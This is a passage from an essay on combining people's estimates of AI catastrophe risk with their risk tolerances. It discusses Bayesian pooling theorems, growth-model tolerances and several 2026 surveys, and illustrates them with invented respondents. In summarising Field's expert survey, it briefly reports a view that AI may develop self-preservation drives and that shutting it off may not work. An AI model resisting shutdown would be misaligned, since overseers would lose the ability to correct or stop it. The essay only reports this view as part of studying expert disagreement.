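|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1% | 38% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 7.3% |
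| 1.25 times likelier before a catastrophe | 1.2% | 43.4% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 9.0% |
| 5 times likelier before a catastrophe | 4.8% | 75.4% | 40.1% | 54.8% | 28.2% |

Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether updating comes before or after pooling, because multiplying everyone's odds by five also multiplies their geometric mean by five. After the stronger warning, the planner stops under every method. After the weaker one, a linear planner with a tolerance of 22.5% proceeds if people update before she pools their estimates, but stops if she pools first and then updates.

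Dietrich regards this kind of inconsistency as a failure of rationality. He wants a group to maximise expected utility and to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so that its preferences after learning something are the ones it had planned to have. A group that doesn't revise its beliefs this way can't carry out stable plans, and someone who controls the timing of information may be able to manipulate its decisions. It can also accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

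The AI safety test from an earlier example shows how such a loss happens. Ana and Ben gave it the same 1% and 38% chances of failure. Before any warning, the linear planner will pay 54.8 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the model fails, refunded if no warning appears. If the warning comes, she pools the updated estimates, values the ticket at 40.1 cents and sells it back at that price. She loses 14.7 cents, and a side bet on whether the warning will appear can spread the loss so that she loses either way.

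Dietrich's theorem identifies which methods avoid this. Its Pareto condition is very weak, since it applies only when people share all their beliefs. If the group meets this condition, depends continuously on its members' preferences and is fully Bayesian, it must add up their utilities and pool their probabilities geometrically, with non-negative belief weights that add up to 1. The theorem excludes the case of exactly two states, where linear pooling also satisfies the conditions. That exception doesn't help with AI, because if "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" are the only states, the only thing anyone can learn is whether the catastrophe happens. If the planner also considers whether a warning appears, there are four states and the theorem applies.

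He illustrates the problem with a new version of the duel, in which the second gentleman doesn't mind dying and may have the better weapon. Under linear pooling, the group initially values the duel at −0.75. The two men then learn that the weapons are equal. Updating the group's earlier probabilities on this news would raise the value to about +0.08, but pooling the men's updated beliefs gives −0.19. Under geometric pooling, the value goes from −0.74 to +0.01, as Bayes' rule requires.

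### Does evidence show who was right?

Whether a planner should want the two orders to agree is debatable. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, describes two experts advising on a possible disease outbreak. The first thinks there is a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, and the second is certain of a severe one. An outbreak then occurs, so the first expert becomes certain that it is mild, while the second remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these new opinions and trusts both experts equally will think mild and severe equally likely. But someone who remembers the original opinions knows that the first expert thought an outbreak unlikely, and so has reason to trust the second more. Averaging the original opinions and then applying Bayes' rule gives a severe outbreak a probability of 91%.

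The gap between 40.1% and 54.8% has the same explanation. The warning was 2.4 times as likely on Ben's estimate as on Ana's. When the planner updates her own linear estimate, she in effect raises Ben's share of the weight from 50% to 71%, much as Critch's machine favours whoever predicted its observations better. If she averages the updated estimates instead, Ben gets no extra weight for his better prediction. He never gets any under geometric pooling, because the weights stay fixed however badly anyone predicts.

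Yang therefore requires the two orders to agree only when the experts gave the same probability to every state that the evidence rules out. The experts then agreed on how likely the evidence was, so the evidence can't show that one of them is the better forecaster. This requirement leads to linear pooling when combined with Savage's sure-thing principle and two conditions that make the planner follow the experts' shared judgements. If the orders must always agree, the planner has to copy one expert. Dietrich avoids that result because his Pareto condition doesn't apply when beliefs differ. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) similarly concludes that linear pooling is consistent with updating as long as the group learns only propositions from its "common ground".

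Evidence about catastrophe rarely meets Yang's requirement. If Ana and Ben agree about what a warning means but disagree about the risk, they must also disagree about how likely the warning is. The planner must then choose between fixed weights and weights that respond to predictions. Letting them respond seems better, since she is listening to Ana and Ben because they may know something. Dietrich points out that varying the weights according to people's opinions doesn't restore Bayesian updating unless one person gets all the weight. But his rules use only present opinions, and a planner who keeps a record of old forecasts can do better. She still faces an awkward choice about when to start pooling, because Ana's 1% and Ben's 38% already reflect earlier evidence, and starting a year earlier would have given her a different estimate today.

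### Whose estimate should count for more

As with the three private tests of an AI model, how to combine estimates depends partly on whether they rest on the same information. Suppose two laboratories each started with an estimate of 1%, then found evidence that raised it to 10%. If they found the same evidence, the pooled estimate should be 10%. If their findings are different and independent, each multiplies the odds by 11, so together they multiply the odds by 121 and the risk is 55%. Linear and geometric pooling with weights that add up to 1 give 10% in both cases, which is too low in the second. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, find that people make the same mistake, because they fail to see that two weak signs of a rare event add up to strong evidence.

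Ana's and Ben's figures are just as ambiguous. If they both started from 10% and then learned from independent evidence, the combined estimate is about 5%. If they both started from 1%, Ana has learned nothing and the combined estimate is Ben's 38%. The ideal planner would treat each estimate as evidence and update on it. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions, which they describe as restrictive, under which this gives the same result as geometric pooling. According to a Paris School of Economics summary of Dietrich's work on Bayesian groups, each kind of group Bayesianism likewise allows only certain weights. Much of the argument about AI is public, so people's opinions about it probably rest on more shared evidence than those of two laboratories with private results, which favours averaging.

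Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a relevant track record, which would be the obvious basis for weighting people's estimates. A person who is good at forecasting elections has not shown skill at forecasting human extinction. There is also no trusted theory to make up for the lack of past cases, as physics does when astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids.

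They add that scoring rules barely detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that he never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, it takes around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule to be 95% sure that the first will score better. The same kind of calculation gives roughly 100,000 if they forecast the same events, which is still more than any tournament could ask for.

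This is a particular problem for geometric pooling. If Ana said one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric estimate would fall by a factor of about 90 and the linear one by half a percentage point. The geometric method therefore relies most on the part of a forecast that can't be checked with scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that pooling forecasts helps, since forecasters may share biases. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and expert forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but the median AI expert still put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median expert forecaster at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't rely on such figures, because a liberal state should not limit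 people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The criticism of the numbers is largely right, and Ana and Ben's case supports it, since the choice of weights alone can reverse the decision. But a government that refuses to use any estimate still has to proceed or stop, and which choice is sensible depends on whether the risk exceeds its tolerance. The appeal to liberal principle doesn't settle which choice should be the default, because people who never agreed to run the risk can also complain that the state is letting others act on the controversial belief that the risk is small. A planner can reasonably ask less of the forecasts. She needs to know only whether the risk is above or below something like 17% or 22%, not whether it is 1% or one in a million.

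### Tolerances from growth models

The values in the rule also need a source. Economists can calculate a tolerance from assumptions about growth and how quickly extra consumption loses its value. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) does this for AI that might kill everyone.

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life for the average American today at six times annual consumption. That multiple rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. Running the AI is worthwhile until the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

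How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If it is 1, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If it is 2, extra consumption loses value faster, and the best plan is to run the AI for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual danger is 2% instead of 1%, the best plan is never to start, since the multiple is already above 5.

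In a second model, extinction is a one-off risk at the moment of adoption. Jones accepts that risk if it is below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is welfare without AI, U₁ is welfare if AI succeeds, and extinction counts as 0. Here b is U₁ − U₀ and L is U₀, so the cutoff is exactly b/(b + L), or t. A LessWrong post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, equates this cutoff with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter". Growiec and Prettner make a similar calculation, and a 2026 revision of their paper gives the figures in the last column. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and discount the future at 3%.

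| Risk aversion | Jones: AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | Jones: AI also halves the death rate | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

The death rate matters so much because extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. Living to 200 instead of 100 is a gain in the same units as the lives at risk. Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings unlimited consumption at once but does nothing for health, discounting the future less cuts Jones's cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the cutoff from about 30% to 91%.

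Growiec and Prettner take 1.5 as a realistic degree of risk aversion and conclude that a planner should accept only a 0.28% risk. If the danger instead keeps growing with consumption, they find that she should never accept it. The 0.28% depends largely on the value they assume for life. They give life no value at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. Using Jones's figure with their growth and discount rates raises the acceptable risk to about 16%.

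Both models assume one probability of catastrophe for everybody. Jones does allow values to differ, and observes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. In an interview with SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, he said that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner share this worry about political leaders and company heads, and say it is unclear how differing preferences would combine. In Baker and colleagues' disaster model, people have conflicting beliefs but the same tastes.

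The pooled rule can combine Jones's tolerances with differing beliefs. Suppose one person has a risk aversion of 2 and a tolerance of 4.9%, and another has a risk aversion close to 1 and a tolerance of 35%. If the planner measures utility in years of today's consumption, Jones's formulas give the first a stake of about 342 and the second a stake of about 538. The bolder person has more at stake here, whereas in the earlier pair Ana, the more cautious, had twice Ben's stake. The pooled tolerance is 23.3%. If the cautious person puts the risk at 5% and the bold one at 36%, both narrowly want to stop. But the average of their estimates is 20.5%, which is below the pooled tolerance, so the planner proceeds with AI development against the wishes of both. If she gave them equal stakes, the pooled tolerance would be 20.0% and she would stop.

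## Do people tolerate AI risk because of their estimates or their values?

A planner who pools people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe separately from their risk tolerances needs both from the same people. Most surveys about AI risk collect only the estimates. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a survey that collected both.

### Estimates and limits from the same people

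*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports survey answers from 111 national-security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom serve or have served in the US government. They were among 350 people invited through professional networks, and they answered between 30 April and 15 July. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Another asked what level of catastrophic risk would be acceptable for society in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Respondents chose a range for each, and the second range is a rough measure of their risk tolerance.

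About a quarter (26%) put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. The institute reports on its web page for *AI and the Future of National Security* that 40% put it at 5% or more. The limits varied just as widely. The largest group (35%) set their limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

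Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45% chose a higher range for the probability than for the limit they find acceptable, 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% chose a lower range for the probability. The survey's headline result, that 61% put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable, combines the first two groups. Together they are 34 of the 56 people, or 31% of everyone who took part.

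Retellings have left out some of this detail. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 61% without mentioning the 56. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their own threshold, but only 45% do. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili described the finding at the launch event as one about losing control of AI. That was a separate question with much higher answers, and the median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years.

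The 39% are 22 people who put the risk below their own limit, so all of them would accept it under the rule that a person proceeds when p is below t. The published figures don't show whether their agreement is spurious, because they give how many people chose each range but not which estimate went with which limit. If all 22 put the risk below 1% and would tolerate 5%, each could adopt anyone else's estimate and give the same answer. But if some put it at 1% with a limit of 5%, and others put it at 15% with a limit of 20%, the first group would switch sides on adopting the second group's estimate.

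The 25 people whose estimates exceed their limits may also differ in their reasons. One might estimate a 30% risk and accept 10%, while another estimates 2% and accepts almost none. The nine people who chose the same range twice can't be classified, because a range of 1% to 5% could contain an estimate of 2% and a limit of 4%, or the reverse. The share who would proceed is therefore between 39% and 55%.

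It is also unclear whether respondents would act on their limits. When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, about 13 people (12%) strongly prioritised safety. So at least 12 of the 25 whose estimate exceeds their limit chose a weaker option.

### How widely estimates differ

Other surveys give a better picture of people's estimates, but don't measure how much risk they would accept. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026, which asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered separately for a world of slow AI progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress,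 where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and compared the two groups' answers.

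| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| National-security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% said at least 5% |
| AI experts, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2050 | Median 1% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | Median 5% |
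| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 89 people before the Harvard talk (Kestin and Soares) | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median 50%, mean 50.5% |
| The same 89 people after it | The same | Median 70%, mean 56.9% |

The researchers' mean is three times their median, so a minority must hold very high estimates. The forecasting panel's results suggest one source of such gaps. Two experts could accept both of the panel's medians for 2050 and still disagree, because one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%. Counting only those two scenarios, their overall estimates would be 1.4% and 4.6%. They would disagree about the speed of AI progress, which a few years of observation might settle.

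The public is sometimes less alarmed than experts and superforecasters. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance to a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that demands for probabilities hide the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% of respondents named existential risk. 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

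The 3% is weaker evidence against high estimates than it looks, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 87% is a verdict like "proceed": it may include both people who see hardly any danger and people who see a great deal but think the benefits are worth it.

### Do experts disagree about facts or about outlook?

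*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' views on AI risk. Field asked 111 AI experts (coincidentally the same number as in the national-security sample) how strongly they agreed with nine statements, and when they thought people should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research. The answers formed two clusters. In one, experts saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and they thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated. In the other, experts saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

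These clusters correlated with preferences about when artificial general intelligence should be built. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while people who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8. Whether an off switch will work is a question of fact, so at least part of the disagreement seems to be about facts that bear on p.

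Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that communication should start with such concepts. That would narrow the disagreement if ignorance causes the lack of concern, but the lack of concern may also cause the ignorance, since someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it.

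Values may still play a part. None of the nine statements is about how much risk would be worth taking, so differences in tolerance could appear only in the preferred timing. Field's sample also included about ten safety researchers, mostly from an AI safety fellowship programme, and only 10% of the people he emailed replied.

### Voters who expect extinction

The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% called it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The magazine published the results as *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The 25% in the title are the voters who called extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top-two issue, more than nine in ten of those who called it likely.

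A ranking of issues measures attention, so it doesn't show that voters have the very high risk tolerance that the title, taken literally, describes. A voter might find even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable and still put rent and health care first, because she has no idea what her vote could do about AI. Two of the magazine's staff, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger remains theoretical for voters who see no effect on their own lives, and Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the danger becomes real to them.

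Poll results on AI risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Voters can agree with that without giving up any other priority, whereas a question that has them pick two issues makes them leave out all the others. Neither kind of question measures how much risk a voter would accept.

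### Swapping one number at a time

A researcher who has each person's estimate, p, and tolerance, t, can work out which of the two is producing the disagreement. She gives everyone the group's estimate, keeps each person's own tolerance and applies the rule again. Then, starting again from the original answers, she gives everyone the group's tolerance and keeps each person's own estimate. Each time, she counts how many answers change.

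The nine people below are invented. Ana and Ben keep their earlier figures. The group's median estimate is 14%, and its median tolerance is 10%. Bold marks answers that have changed.

| Person | Estimate p | Tolerance t | Own answer | Group's p, own t | Own p, group's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 5% | proceed | **stop** | proceed |
| Ben | 38% | 40% | proceed | proceed | **stop** |
| Farid | 2% | 10% | proceed | **stop** | proceed |
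| Gita | 5% | 30% | proceed | proceed | proceed |
| Hugo | 8% | 5% | stop | stop | **proceed** |
| Ines | 14% | 12% | stop | stop | stop |
| Jonas | 20% | 10% | stop | stop | stop |
| Kim | 30% | 20% | stop | **proceed** | stop |
| Lena | 50% | 3% | stop | stop | stop |

Replacing the estimates changes three answers, and replacing the tolerances changes two. Of the four people who want to proceed, Ana and Farid want to because their estimates are low, and Ben wants to because his tolerance is high.

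With the group's tolerance, four people want to proceed and five want to stop, the same totals as before, but Ben and Hugo have swapped sides. A researcher who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that tolerances made no difference.

Gita is a harder case. Her low estimate and her high tolerance are each enough to make her proceed, so replacing only one of them with the group's figure never changes her answer. The researcher instead replaces both, one after the other, and credits the change to the replacement that caused it. Since the order matters, the researcher tries both orders and splits the credit. The group's figures favour stopping, because the 14% estimate is above the 10% tolerance, so the decisions to explain are those of the four people who would proceed. Ana and Farid count towards estimates, Ben towards tolerances, and Gita half towards each, which gives 2.5 for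 estimates and 1.5 for tolerances.

I would not rely on a margin that small. Using means instead of medians changes the group's figures to 18.7% and 15%. The first method then gives a tie, with three changes each, because Ines would now proceed under the group's tolerance. Anyone applying the method in practice should report the results with both means and medians.

### Beliefs about benefits inside the tolerance

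The method treats t as a measure of values, but t also depends on what a person expects AI to deliver. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about these expectations between 16 June and 7 July 2026 and reported the answers in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Advanced economies would grow 5% a year in 2050 under rapid progress, up from about 2% over the past two decades. But the experts expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat, at about 5.5 on a 0 to 10 scale.

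Bostrom's threshold of 97% depends on such forecasts, because it assumes that success would add 1,360 years to the 40 that people have left. If success added only ten years, the difference between rapid and slow progress in the experts' forecast, the threshold would be 10/50, or 20%. This figure is rough, since a forecast for 2100 mostly concerns people not yet born. Someone who judged success only by reported life satisfaction would expect almost no gain, and so would tolerate almost no risk.

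O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the UK public picked the same top three harms (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime) but disagreed widely about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the UK public, in a 2023 survey, did not believe it would. The public was also about three times as likely to say that the risks outweigh the benefits (28% against 9%). A survey that recorded only p and t would probably have made the researchers look more tolerant of risk, even though much of the difference was a disagreement about what AI will do for people.

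The wording of the national-security survey creates a version of this problem. Respondents had to say what risk is acceptable in return for AI *leadership*, so their limits depend on what they think would happen if another country led. Two people with the same values could give limits of 1% and 20% if only the second expects China to take the lead and misuse it. Describing the same benefits and the same alternative to everyone before asking for a limit would remove much of the problem.

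### Tolerances that follow estimates

Ben's tolerance of 40% is only just above his estimate of 38%, which would be suspicious in a real respondent. Someone who has already decided to support AI development, and then has to state how dangerous it is, may choose a limit high enough to make that support consistent with the estimate. The swapping method would count that limit as a genuine difference in values.

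The national-security data offer some evidence that people don't always do this, since 25 of the 56 respondents gave an estimate above their own limit. But those 25 may have chosen a low limit as a protest.

A good test would change people's estimates and check whether their limits on acceptable risk change too. The Harvard event shows that this is feasible. After a talk of about 13 minutes and a longer discussion with questions, 60% of the people who had known little about the topic had raised their estimate, and none had lowered it. Kestin and Soares asked nothing about acceptable risk. If they had asked before and after the event, a limit that rose with the estimate would have suggested that people were basing their limits on their estimates rather than their values. A simpler safeguard is to ask a random half of the sample for a limit before anyone mentions probabilities.

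### Different catastrophes

The estimates in the table above refer to very different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe would kill more than 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive, about 80 times the threshold in the national-security survey. Someone who gave 1% to the first event and someone who gave 5% to the second might agree completely.

The conditions differ as well. The p in the rule is the probability of catastrophe if development proceeds. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that it does, but people answering an unconditional question about 2050 may allow for governments stepping in. The median expert on the forecasting panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who expects such restrictions to work could give a low estimate for 2050 and still think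 unrestricted development extremely dangerous.

Public statements are even less precise. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) collects several. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade. Dario Amodei's 25% refers to things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction.

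*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better designed for this purpose. For each risk, its 272 experts estimated a probability distribution over the severity of harm in the next five years. A planner could use such answers to find each expert's probability of a catastrophe of any given size.

### Samples that select for the answer

Every survey here relied on people who chose to take part. Three quarters of the Harvard audience had no academic affiliation, but the whole audience had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their sample probably contains too many people who regard AI as an important policy issue.

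Selection distorts the results in a more specific way when the people in the sample work on AI. Even if estimates and tolerances are unrelated in the wider population, people with a high estimate and a low tolerance will mostly refuse to join an AI company or will leave it, as the researcher Jacob Coxon recently left Anthropic, accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Those who remain will have either low estimates or both high estimates and high tolerances. Inside the company, estimates and tolerances will therefore seem to rise together, and nearly everyone will favour proceeding. An interviewer would find a consensus with the mixture of reasons that Mongin objected to. Some of those who remain may also have stayed because they think a competitor would build the technology anyway, a reason that isn't reflected in p or t.

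### What the published answers allow

We can partly tell whether estimates or values divide people even without knowing which estimate went with which limit. If everyone in the national-security survey shared an estimate of 3%, the 35% with a limit below 1% would still refuse the risk, and the 26% with a limit of 5% or more would still accept it. If everyone instead shared a limit of 5%, the 40% who put the risk at 5% or more would refuse, and those with lower estimates would accept. Differences in either estimates or tolerance are therefore enough to divide this group. Better evidence about the risk may not end the argument, since people who agreed on the estimate could still have different limits, although better evidence about the benefits might bring those limits closer together.

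It is still unknown how much of the actual division comes from estimates and how much from values, or how many of the agreements among the 22 people who would accept the risk are spurious. The surveys of AI researchers and voters covered here include no limits, so any claim that these groups are reckless or cautious by temperament is a guess. The paired answers do exist for the 56 national-security respondents, and the institute has invited outside researchers to work with the dataset, so someone could run the swap in an afternoon. The result would be imprecise with so few people: even if the 56 were a random sample, the 39% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in each direction.
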